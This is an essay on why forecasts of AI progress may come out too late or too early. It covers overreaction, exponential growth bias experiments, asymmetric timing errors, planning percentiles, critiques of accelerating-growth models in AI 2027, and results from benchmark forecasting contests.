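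Bordalo and colleagues also looked for effects of reputation. Individuals overreacted both in the survey that keeps its forecasters anonymous and in the one that prints their names, so a wish to stand out cannot be the whole explanation. They also found little sign that forecasters feared one kind of error more than the other. Such a fear should push the average error away from zero, but the average errors were small except for interest rates. These results are only weak evidence that reputation doesn't distort AI forecasts, because the incentives differ. An economist who forecasts growth probably loses about as much by guessing too high as too low, and gets another chance next quarter. A researcher who forecasts human-level AI may make only one prediction that people remember, and may retire before anyone can check it.

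None of these studies tests AI forecasters. The regression needs many revisions and known outcomes, and human-level AI has no outcome yet. The economists also forecast about a year ahead, whereas dates for human-level AI are often decades away. Still, the results suggest caution in reading surveys that report only a group's median answer. A slow-moving median doesn't show that individual respondents are stubborn, since they may each be overreacting to different news.

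The results also suggest that forecasts can be too late even when forecasters aren't overcorrecting for past failures, because forecasters can underreact to new evidence. The errors from underreaction roughly cancel if good and bad news alternate, but not if the news keeps pointing the same way. For example, the median date for some AI achievement might move from 2060 to 2050 and then to 2045, and each time still be later than the evidence supported, because the group had taken in only part of each surprise.

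### Failures of nerve and the sceptics who were right

In his chapter, Clarke called excessive caution a "failure of nerve". It happens when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they point to an inescapable conclusion. Clarke thought this was more common than his other category, the "failure of imagination".

In one of his cases, a professor named A. W. Bickerton argued in 1926 that no projectile could reach the moon. To escape the earth's gravity, a projectile must travel at 7 miles a second, and at that speed each gram of it has about 15,180 calories of kinetic energy. A gram of nitroglycerine, which Bickerton called the most violent explosive, supplies fewer than 1,500. That is less than a tenth of the energy the explosive would need to lift itself, let alone a payload, so he judged the idea "basically impossible".

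Bickerton's figure for the projectile is correct to within a fraction of a percent, yet a Soviet probe hit the moon in 1959. He had wrongly assumed that the fuel has to escape too. A rocket burns most of its fuel near the earth and passes the energy to a much smaller payload, so by his figures each pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine. The weight of the tanks and engines makes the true ratio much higher, but still finite. The rocket pioneers Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard had also pointed out years before that other fuels hold more energy per gram.

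Bickerton was badly wrong because he had misunderstood the problem. Nothing in Clarke's account suggests that Bickerton was correcting for earlier failures. Most of Clarke's other examples are also forecasts that were far too cautious for reasons other than overcorrection.

In the essay *Overconfident Pessimism*, Luke Muehlhauser described a related habit among the scientists he talked to, many of them computer scientists. They would agree that the future is very hard to predict, then say confidently that some difficult technology was more than fifty years away. He compared them with Wilbur Wright, who recalled in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Wright's story is easier to believe because it embarrassed him, though it rests on his memory of a private remark.

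According to Muehlhauser, Wright saw no way to solve the problem and took his own ignorance as evidence that flight was far off. A person who doesn't know how hard a problem is should widen the range of possible dates in both directions. On this view, a forecaster who once said 10 to 30 years and proved too optimistic might now say 5 to 100. A forecaster who instead said 50 to 100 would be claiming to have learned that the early dates are impossible.

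Muehlhauser also suspected a double standard. Doubting that AI will come soon and saying that it won't both feel like proper scientific caution, but the second is a confident prediction. A commenter on the essay thought scientists were simply playing a role. "We know very little" and "AI is fifty years off" both sound like "a serious frown", the commenter wrote, and a failed negative prediction doesn't make anyone look like a mere enthusiast.

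But the two statements are more consistent than Muehlhauser claimed. John McCarthy's estimate of five to five hundred years implies that he knew very little. If every year in that range is equally likely, there is a 91% chance that the wait exceeds fifty years. If every doubling of the wait is equally likely instead, so that 5 to 10 years has the same chance as 50 to 100, the chance is 50%. A scientist who knows little can therefore honestly say that a technology is probably more than fifty years away, but whether that is reasonable depends on how she spreads her uncertainty across the range.

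Another commenter raised a more basic objection, asking how anyone could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. Muehlhauser agreed and withdrew the charge, adding a note that he couldn't call the scientists overconfident without knowing how their other predictions had turned out.

The same objection applies to Clarke. He wrote about aeroplanes, electric light and rockets because they exist, so the sceptics who said they never would were all wrong. His list leaves out the people who dismissed machines that nobody ever built. Commenters on Muehlhauser's essay supplied some of the missing cases. Sceptics have been right about perpetual motion and, so far, about cheap flying cars, although engineers have built vehicles that both drive and fly.

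Clarke drew his sceptics from technologies that have since arrived, so he could find only sceptics who were wrong. The auditor's record has the opposite bias, because it covers technologies that have not arrived, and any forecast it can find for those was too early. Neither Clarke nor Muehlhauser attempted a fair count, which would start with everything that experts in 1900 called impossible or distant and follow each item to the present.

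Without such a count, it is hard to know how far to trust the lesson Clarke drew. In about 1964 he wrote that any prediction that sounds reasonable will look "ridiculously conservative" within 20 or at most 50 years (quoted in *Arthur C Clarke and the futurist's inflection point*, 2018). He too was correcting for past errors, those of people who had doubted aircraft and rockets, and such a correction can outlast the conditions that justified it. *Remembering the future* (2017), a post on the same blog, judges Clarke's own predictions from the 1950s and 1960s remarkably good for the next 25 or 30 years and bad beyond that.

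## How people misjudge exponential growth

People underestimate compound growth even when they have no earlier failures to correct for. Wagenaar and Sagaria showed this in a 1975 experiment. They gave people figures for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what the figure would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so if the pattern continues, the answer is about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it, or under 2,200 in this example.

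Participants behaved as if they knew that the series grew by a constant factor but used too small a factor. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes the model that fitted their answers. In this model, a person multiplies by αe^(βb) each year instead of the true growth factor, e^b. α is a general willingness to name large numbers, usually about 1 or slightly more, and β is the share of the growth rate that the person takes into account, typically below 0.2. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, someone who should multiply by 2.7 each year multiplies by 1.2, and reaches about 400 instead of 22,000. Estimating one year at a time did not help, because people used the same small multiplier at every step.

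Five numbers don't determine a rule, however. The simplest polynomial curve through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 reaches only about 4,350 after five more years, so someone who continued it perfectly would still be counted as greatly underestimating the growth. Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether people extrapolate this way. They gave 128 psychology students in Leiden three, five or seven points from the same exponential curve. Polynomials through more points rise faster, so students fitting them should have given higher answers when shown more points. Instead, the answers of students who saw seven points were about a third as high as those of students who saw three.

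Wagenaar and Timmers suggested that people judge growth from the first few differences between the numbers, which are smaller when the points are closer together. The students had only 20 seconds for each problem, so the experiment measured their first impressions.

In experiments published in 1979, the same two researchers replaced the numbers with duckweed spreading over a pond. If duckweed doubles its area daily and fills the pond on day 30, it covers less than 1% of the pond on day 23. Participants again underestimated the growth, and seeing more stages of it again made their estimates worse.

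Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors when extrapolating decreasing series than increasing ones. About a quarter of the people shown decreasing series as numbers extrapolated them correctly.

In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the still much-cited 1975 experiment "seriously flawed" and criticises researchers for repeating its results without checking them. The experiment's exact percentages therefore deserve some caution. But the general finding doesn't depend on them, since later researchers found the same error with different tasks and with growth rates that they stated outright.

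### Measuring the bias in savers and borrowers

In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) looked for the error in American surveys from 1977 and 1983. The surveys asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate this implied. Someone who answers $1,200 may call that 20% interest. But the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month, so the true rate is about 35% a year. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences.

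This is a correlation, and the survey question is an imperfect measure. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, point out that it takes several steps of arithmetic, so people can get it wrong for reasons unrelated to compounding. They developed a more direct measure. For one dollar that grows at rate i for T periods, they assumed that a person expects a final value of

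(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

This α, which is different from the one in the 1975 model, measures how accurately the person understands compounding. If α is 1, the second term disappears and the formula gives the correct value, (1 + i)^T. If α is 0, it gives 1 + iT, which is straight-line growth. For values in between, the person's estimate grows as if only part of the interest earned further interest.

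One of their questions was about $100 that grows by 10% a period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673. For a person with α = 0.53, the first term is 1.053^20, or 2.81, and the second is 0.47 × 0.1 × 20, or 0.94. They add up to 3.75, so this person expects $375. The table compares this with a quantity that doubles every period, which is much faster growth than most savers ever see, so the last column only illustrates how the formula behaves.

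| Accuracy (α) | $100 after 20 periods at 10% | 1 after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight line) | $300 | 11 |
| 0.53 | $375 | 75 |
| 0.9 | $580 | 614 |
| 1 (correct) | $673 | 1,024 |

Levy and Tasoff put ten questions to 569 American adults from a nationally representative panel and paid them for accuracy. The median α was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means ignoring compounding altogether and 1 means accounting for it correctly. A third of the participants had an α of 0, and only 4% were completely correct. People with more education did no better. Participants had a week to answer and could use any tool they liked, but only 6% reported using an online calculator. That group had an average α of 0.84, although people who choose to use a calculator may also be better at such problems without one. For a second set of questions, Levy and Tasoff showed about a third of the participants a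 graph of the growth, but it made no difference.

The bias matters little when growth is slow. After 20 periods of 5% growth, even a person who ignores compounding underestimates the total by only 25%, and one with an α of 0.9 underestimates it by 5%. But after ten doublings, the same two people underestimate it by 99% and 40%.

Most people also don't realise how inaccurate they are. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (2017), Levy and Tasoff gave 96 students 32 questions and banned calculators. One randomly chosen question paid up to $25, depending on accuracy, and nothing if the answer was off by half or more. Students first said how much they would pay to receive the correct answer. They earned an average of $11.33 without help, so the correct answer would have earned them about $13.67 more, but their average offer was only $5.70. Overall, 86% were overconfident, and the least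 accurate students tended to be the most overconfident.

The students also offered an average of $4.59 to use a spreadsheet, although it did not significantly improve the answers of those who received one. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, similarly found that what people would pay for help with arithmetic had little to do with how much the help was worth. People who misjudge compound growth are therefore unlikely to look for help or to know what kind they need.

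### Experiments during the Covid-19 pandemic

Recorded coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling about every three days in March 2020. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with American participants in the second half of that month.

Participants first estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period, by 45.7%. Since their early guesses were too high, they were not simply playing down the epidemic. But conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, so poor arithmetic may not be the whole explanation.

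In the next study, the researchers warned some participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and told them that cases kept doubling every three days. The warning partly corrected their estimates of past growth. In the last study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. One group first estimated the number for four intermediate dates, three days apart. Their final estimates were about 2.7 times as high as the other group's.

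Working in steps made no difference in the 1975 study, probably because participants had to work out the growth rate themselves, and dividing the problem into steps cannot correct a wrong rate. Lammers and colleagues instead told participants the doubling time and matched the steps to it, so each step required only one doubling.

People also underestimate exponential growth less when they are given a doubling time instead of a daily percentage. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, researchers told one group that cases were growing by 26% a day and another that they were doubling every three days. These rates are almost the same, and both turn 974 cases into nearly a million after 30 days. The median answer was 15,000 in the group given the percentage and 256,000 in the group given the doubling time. In the first group, 90% of answers were biased, compared with 67% in the second.

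For slower growth, the researchers described the rate as either 9% a day or doubling every eight days. The correct answer was about 13,000 in both cases. The median answer was 5,000 when people heard the daily percentage and 15,000, slightly too high, when they heard the doubling time.

Both groups did worst when judging the effect of changing from the faster rate to the slower one. The correct answer was a difference of about 985,000 cases. The median answer was 8,600 in the group given daily percentages and 82,000 in the group given doubling times. AI forecasters face a similar problem when they estimate the effect of a change in doubling time.

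### Whether AI forecasters make the same error

None of these experiments asked people to judge AI progress, and most of the participants were students or members of the public. People who follow AI closely usually describe growth in doubling times, which makes the error smaller. They also often plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. A forecaster who extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart, or has a computer do it, doesn't have to compound the growth mentally.

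Logarithmic charts can mislead in other ways, though. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* reports that both linear and logarithmic scales can strongly distort how people interpret a graph when the scale doesn't suit the context. For example, on a logarithmic chart the step from 1 hour to 10 looks the same size as the step from 10 hours to 100, so a reader may read the line correctly but not realize how much larger the second step is.

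*Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of the research, notes that the bias occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. Calculation tools help only people who use them, and most of Levy and Tasoff's participants did not use a calculator even though they were being paid for accuracy. Similarly, an AI researcher who gives dates for dozens of milestones in a survey may not calculate a trend for any of them.

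A computed trend also covers only the quantity that someone has measured. Forecasters might use it to estimate how long a task AI systems will be able to complete two years from now, but they have to judge for themselves whether companies will then use those systems to replace accountants, and the bias could return in that judgment. The bias therefore more plausibly explains quick survey answers than forecasts that extend a trend by calculation.

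### Miscalculating growth or doubting that it will continue

A forecast can be too low because the forecaster miscalculates growth or because she expects growth to slow. Suppose AI systems can complete one-hour tasks today, and this time horizon has been doubling every six months. If the trend continues for two years, the horizon will reach 16 hours. Ann expects the trend to continue but adds an hour every six months instead of doubling, so she forecasts 5 hours. Ben calculates correctly but expects the doubling time to lengthen to ten months, so he also forecasts about 5 hours.

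If the horizon reaches 16 hours, both forecasts are too low by 11 hours. Ann could have corrected hers with a calculator. Ben's arithmetic was already correct, so he would have needed evidence that whatever drives the trend was likely to last to change his mind.

The experiments establish only Ann's mistake. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited", and Levy and Tasoff fixed the interest rate, so participants had no reason to expect a slowdown. The pandemic studies are less clear. Lammers and colleagues told participants in the last study that cases were doubling every three days, but not that this would continue, and some participants may have expected social distancing to work. Making intermediate estimates gave participants no new information about the virus, so most of the increase probably came from better arithmetic. But participants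 may also have taken the three-day steps as a hint that the researchers expected cases to double at each one.

Ben's doubt may be reasonable. Most growth eventually slows, and the American epidemic did slow in April 2020, so a participant who predicted that cases would keep doubling every three days would have guessed too high. Doubt becomes a bias when forecasters keep expecting slowdowns that don't come, as official forecasters of solar power did for years.

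This distinction also helps separate exponential growth bias from overcorrection. Remembering AI's early failures gives someone a reason to expect the current trend to break, as Ben does, but it doesn't explain why Ann adds where she should multiply.

The simplest way to tell the two mistakes apart is to ask forecasters for both the growth rate and the final value they expect. If the final value is lower than the rate implies, they have miscalculated. If the two match, their mistake is about the trend. A forecast of the final value alone, such as the low forecast of AI companies' revenue in Epoch AI's analysis, could result from either mistake.

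## Why timing errors are asymmetric when growth compounds

A forecaster who compounds correctly can still get a date wrong, because she has to estimate how fast the quantity grows, how high it is now and what level the event requires. Suppose the quantity is at level C today and doubles every d months. After t months it has doubled t/d times and stands at C × 2^(t/d). It reaches the required level R when 2^(t/d) equals R/C. The number of doublings between C and R is the base-2 logarithm of R/C, so the wait is

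T = d × log₂(R/C)

For example, a quantity that has to grow 1,024-fold needs ten doublings. If each takes 6 months, the wait is 60 months. If R is eight times as high as the forecaster thought, the quantity needs three more doublings, which add 18 months. An eightfold error in R or C moves the date by three doubling times, however long the wait is.

An error in the doubling time d changes the whole wait by the same proportion. If a forecaster expects each doubling to take 6 months and it takes 9, ten doublings take 90 months instead of 60, and forty take 360 instead of 240. How much this matters compared with an error in R depends on how many doublings remain. If d is twice as long as she thought, the event arrives three of her doubling times late when three doublings remain, and ten late when ten remain. Underestimating R by a factor of eight would also make the event three doubling times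 late.

This is why an imprecise measurement can still support a fairly precise date. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out that if its time horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the predicted arrival of a given capability would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. In the underlying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's time horizon. If their tasks were unusually easy for AI systems, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would change little.

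Some large discrepancies in the same paper amount to modest delays under the formula. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, so a horizon measured in maintainers' time would be much shorter and, at seven months per doubling, would reach any given length 16 to 29 months later. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, which corresponds to a delay of 14 to 18 months.

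Large uncertainty about R still matters. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated when AI would be able to do all the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, only much faster and more cheaply. AI's time horizon was then 15 minutes. Eli Lifland thought it would have to reach about 10 years of working time, but his 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. His interval for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, with a central value of 4.5 months.

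Putting these values into the constant-rate formula gives a central wait of 73 months. Varying only the required horizon across its interval, a 14,400-fold range, gives waits from 42 to 104 months. Varying only the doubling time, a range of less than fourfold, gives 41 to 147. (The model that Lifland and Jurkovic built also let the doubling time change and made other adjustments, so these are not its results.)

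People who discuss how compounding affects forecasts often confuse three asymmetries: in the size of errors in the predicted level, in the spread of possible dates, and in the consequences of being wrong.

### Errors in levels

Suppose a forecaster expects the time horizon to be 16 hours in a year's time, and the true doubling time is four months, which means three doublings a year. The horizon will be 128 hours, eight times what she expected, if progress runs a year ahead of her forecast, and 2 hours, an eighth of what she expected, if it runs a year behind.

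Her forecast is too low by 112 hours in one case and too high by only 14 in the other, although the date is off by a year in both. If the two cases are equally likely, the average outcome is 65 hours, about four times her forecast. A critic who averaged her errors in hours would conclude that she tends to forecast too low, even though her dates have no bias.

Comparing levels as ratios avoids the problem, since she is off by a factor of eight in either direction. It also gives a better sense of how serious a level error is. AI companies' actual revenue was 1.9 times the 2025 forecast, slightly less than one doubling, although the $14.4 billion gap sounds larger.

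Percentage errors don't solve the problem, because they favour low forecasts. Suppose the horizon is equally likely to be 2, 16 or 128 hours. A forecast of 16 hours has an average error of 263% of the actual value, mainly because it would be 700% too high if the answer were 2. A forecast of 2 hours, the lowest possible value, would rank best, with an average error of 62%, because a forecast can never be more than 100% too low.

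*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) demonstrated the effect with simulated daily prices of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the correct average. Another ignored the data and predicted 0.05 every day. The second forecaster had a much lower percentage error and a slightly lower absolute error. Gneiting warns that scoring by percentage error, which is common in business, encourages forecasts that are much too low.

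### Errors in dates

Kwa and colleagues counted a month as 167 working hours. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes 3.8 doublings. For illustration, the table shows what happens if the true rate is two, three or four doublings a year.

| Doublings a year | Horizon after one year | Months until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 hours | 22.8 |
| 3 | 96 hours | 15.2 |
| 4 | 192 hours | 11.4 |
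| Average of the three | 112 hours | 16.5 |

At three doublings a year, AI would reach the month-long horizon in 15.2 months. At two doublings a year it would take 7.6 months longer, but at four it would take only 3.8 months less. If the three rates are equally likely, the average wait is 16.5 months, which is longer than the 15.2 months at the average rate.

This follows from Jensen's inequality. If a function's graph curves upward, the average of its values is higher than its value at the average input. With g doublings a year, the wait is 12 × 3.8/g months, and the graph of 1/g curves upward. A slight drop in g adds a lot of time when g is small, and the wait grows without limit as g approaches zero. When g is already large, a further increase saves little because the wait can't fall below zero.

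The level after one year is 12 × 2^g hours, and that graph curves upward too. Uncertainty about the rate therefore makes the average level higher, and the average date later, than if growth were certain to proceed at the average rate. A forecaster who has used only her best guess of the rate, and then accounts for her uncertainty about it, should raise her average forecast of next year's horizon but push back her average date for the month-long horizon.

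Forecasters should move their dates earlier because progress compounds only if they have been extrapolating linearly. For a forecaster who already accounts for compounding, uncertainty about the growth rate adds a longer tail of late arrivals but shouldn't change her median date. If three doublings a year is her median growth rate, 15.2 months is still her median wait.

A wider range of possible growth rates lengthens the tail of late arrival dates. METR put the trend at roughly one to four doublings a year. At the midpoint of that range, the same 3.8 doublings would take 18.2 months. The fastest rate would shorten the wait by 6.8 months, and the slowest would lengthen it by 27.4 months.

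However, whether there is a long late tail depends on how the uncertainty is distributed. It appears when the possible growth rates spread about equally to both sides of the best guess, or when slow rates are the more extreme possibility. It doesn't appear if a forecaster thinks that doubling times of 3, 4 and 5 months are equally likely, because the waits are then evenly spaced at 11.4, 15.2 and 19 months. The statistical interval that Kwa and colleagues gave for the long-run doubling time stretches slightly further towards short doubling times than long ones, so it doesn't produce a long late tail either.

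Lifland's estimate of the doubling time is 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9 months that extends further toward slow growth than toward fast growth. In his time-horizon model, the 80% interval for the arrival of the superhuman coder ran from 2025 to 2039, with a median of 2027. After he revised the model in May 2025, the interval ran from 2026 to 2052, with a median of 2029. Several other uncertain inputs, including the required horizon, also contributed to the late ends of these intervals.

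Adding up the median times for several stages can give a date that is too early, even if each median is accurate. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal notes that the median of a sum can be larger than the sum of the medians when the distributions have long upper tails. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each equally likely to take 3, 6 or 12 months. The median for each stage is 6 months, so a forecaster might expect 12 months in total. But five of the nine equally likely combinations take 15 months or more, and the median total is 15 months.

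### The cost of being early or late

Someone preparing for an event may have good reason to plan for a date other than the median. Suppose a government agency must choose the month by which it will be ready to test a new kind of AI system. Suppose also, again for illustration, that each month the system exists before the tests are ready causes three units of loss, and each month the tests are ready before the system arrives causes one.

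Let F(x) be the probability that the system arrives by month x. If the agency moves its target slightly earlier than month x, it saves three units per month moved if the system has arrived by month x, and loses one unit per month moved if it hasn't. Moving the target earlier is worthwhile as long as 3F(x) > 1 − F(x), which means F(x) > 1/4. The best target is therefore the 25th percentile, the date by which the agency thinks the system is 25% likely to have arrived.

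In general, if each month of lateness costs a and each month of earliness costs b, the expected cost of planning for month x is

a × E[months late] + b × E[months early]

where E stands for the average over all possible arrival dates. The slope of this cost is aF(x) − b(1 − F(x)). It is zero when F(x) = b/(a + b), and since F(x) never falls as x increases, that point is a minimum. Equal costs give the median. Reversing the agency's costs gives the 75th percentile, as for the forecaster who feared for her reputation.

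If the system is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 months, the agency should plan for month 10. Its expected loss is then 15 units, compared with 20 if it plans for the median, month 20. People outside AI use the same rule. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) mentions electricity grid operators deciding how much reserve capacity to hold and traders placing bids. For both groups, the best forecast is a percentile set by the ratio of their costs.

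The 25th percentile is the best target only if losses rise linearly with the delay. If each loss grows with the square of the delay, as it might if harm builds on itself, the best target in this example is between months 14 and 15. Under the general rule for squared losses, which Gneiting describes, the best target depends on how far away the late dates are as well as how likely they are, so a long late tail would pull it later. With linear losses, only the probabilities on each side of the target matter.

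*Shading* means deliberately choosing a date before the median. It differs from bias because the agency plans for month 10 but still thinks the system has an even chance of arriving by month 20. If the agency made many such plans and its probabilities were sound, about three-quarters of the systems would arrive after their target dates. An auditor who mistook the targets for median forecasts would conclude that the agency was biased towards early dates.

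The opposite mistake is also possible. If half the systems arrived before their targets, the targets would look like unbiased medians, but the agency had given each system only a 25% chance of arriving by then. Its real beliefs would have been biased towards late dates, and the shading would have hidden that bias.

A published date can't reveal bias unless the forecaster says what it represents. Gneiting quotes economists who observed that people asked for their "best prediction" may report an average, a most likely value, a median or some other percentile. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats the whole probability distribution as the forecast, and the choice of a single number from it as a decision that depends on how harmful different errors would be. Someone who warns that AI could transform the economy by 2030 may be giving a median or a prudent planning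 date. The warning implies that forecasters with later medians are wrong only if 2030 is a median. The harm from being caught unprepared is a reason to prepare early, but it doesn't make an early arrival more likely.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

If doublings speed up, a forecaster who assumes a constant doubling time will predict dates that are too late. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. The first n doublings then take a total of 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The table compares this with a constant doubling time and with growth that slows at a similar rate. The figures are again only illustrations.

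| Doublings | Each takes 90% as long as the last | Constant | Each takes 110% as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 months | 35 months | 43 months |
| 10 | 46 months | 70 months | 112 months |
| 20 | 61 months | 140 months | 401 months |
| 30 | 67 months | 210 months | 1,151 months |

If growth is accelerating, the constant-rate forecast of 7 months per doubling is 6 months too late for the fifth doubling, 24 months too late for the tenth and about 79 months too late for the twentieth. The second doubling takes 6.3 months, so the error for that doubling is only 0.7 months. The twentieth takes less than one month, so the error is more than six. These errors are all in the same direction, so they add up instead of cancelling.

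Updating the forecast reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The tenth doubling took 2.7 months. If the forecaster uses that figure, she will expect the next ten doublings to take 27 months, but they will take only 16. Her predicted dates can be too late every time even if she always extrapolates from the newest data, does the arithmetic correctly and doesn't overcorrect for past failures.

If growth slows instead, the constant-rate forecast for the twentieth doubling is 261 months too early, a much larger error than if growth accelerates. The possibility of acceleration therefore shortens the average wait less than one might expect. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same changes of 10% per doubling in their model, and Lifland gave a 45% probability to acceleration, 45% to a constant rate and 10% to slowing. With those weights, the average wait for twenty doublings in the table is 131 months,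 only 9 months less than at the constant rate, even though he thought acceleration was four and a half times as likely as slowing.

The accelerating quantity in the table completes any number of doublings within 70 months, because the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (7/0.1 = 70). With the 4.5-month doubling time in Lifland and Jurkovic's model, the limit is 45 months. As titotal points out, this limit doesn't depend on the starting level or the required level. In this model, an AI system that could handle only nanosecond-long tasks today would handle trillion-year tasks before the end of 2029. When titotal entered a date in 2030, beyond the limit, the formula returned a complex number.

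The limit comes from the assumption that each doubling will always be faster than the last by the same proportion. If each doubling took 95% as long as the last instead of 90%, the limit would be 140 months instead of 70. If the doubling times shrank towards a minimum of 2 months instead of towards zero, there would be no limit. Suppose the first doubling still takes 7 months, but only the part above that minimum, initially 5 months, shrinks by 10% each time. The first three doublings then take 19.6 months, compared with 19.0 under the original rule. A forecaster could not distinguish the two rules at that stage using realistic data, even though only the original rule reaches infinity in month 70.

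A famous population forecast shows how long such a formula can fit. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population over about 2,000 years, as IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) recounts. The equation, which Mediafax's *Sfârșitul lumii, calculat pentru vineri, 13 noiembrie 2026* (2026) reprints, is

N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

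where N is the number of people and t is the year. The population becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, on 13 November 2026. Starting from 1960, the first doubling takes about 34 years, the next about 17, and each one after that half as long again.

During the 1970s and 1980s, this equation's forecasts were more accurate than many demographers' projections, but actual population began to fall behind the curve around 1993. The equation gives about 63 billion people for the start of 2024. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports a United Nations estimate of about 8.2 billion for that year. Birth rates had fallen, which the equation did not allow for. Three decades of good forecasts were evidence that growth had been accelerating, but not that it would keep accelerating up to the equation's limit.

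An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because a time horizon compares AI with people. Kwa and colleagues note that a future artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite one. Asked to explain the idea in *50*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk (Filan, 2026), Lifland said that AI systems will eventually be better than the best people at tasks of every length. Their success rate would then stay above 50% however long the task, so no finite number could describe their horizon.

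If Lifland is right, the trend must at some point grow faster than any exponential, since an exponential curve never reaches infinity. It would still be unclear when this will happen, or whether each doubling will take 10% less time than the last. Lifland told Filan that the shape of the accelerating curve is very hard to set. He based it mainly on his own sense of how much harder it is to move from one task length to a longer one, and gave some weight to how well the curve fitted past data.

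The original model fixed the shortening at 10%, and Lifland later added uncertainty about it. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that correcting all the faults found by titotal and another critic moved the time-horizon model's median, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029.

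## Forecasts of AI test scores since 2021

Researchers can check forecasts of AI test scores within a year or two, so these forecasts offer a quick check on whether forecasters underestimate progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, offered prize money for such forecasts, and he published the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

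### The 2021 contest

One of the benchmarks, MATH, consists of problems from contests for the best American high-school mathematicians. Computer science students who tried them got 40% to 90% right. Cotra and Piper (2023) note in Planned Obsolescence that MATH's creators thought substantial progress would probably need better algorithms as well as larger models. Another benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and guessing would score about 25%.

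When the contest opened, the best scores were 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. The median forecasts for June 2022 were 12.7% and 57.1%, but the actual scores were 50.3% and 68%. The forecasters had also predicted just over 50% on MATH for June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, but AI reached that level three years early.

Both results were far into the upper tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. The forecasters came closer on the other two benchmarks. They predicted 73% on a test of recognising actions in short videos, and the result was somewhat higher. They predicted 70.4% on a test of recognising images altered to mislead the system, and the result was somewhat lower.

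Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may have made them look more confident than they were. Eli Lifland, a participant, later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result if there had been no limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, with no limit on the distribution. The group gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3%, even with four more years to reach it.

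Whether a forecast for a single benchmark looks too high or too low can depend on the exact deadline, as it did for MATH. A language model called Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50%, and its results were published on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost 6 points too high. The forecasters still deserve criticism, because they thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely.

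A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that forecasters look at how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks. On one called LAMBADA, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication, almost the same jump as on MATH.

Steinhardt thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He had considered the MATH forecasts aggressive, and believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. This is weak evidence, because none of these researchers had written down a numerical forecast.

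### The second round

On 17 July 2022 Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for June 2023. The best scores by then were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU.

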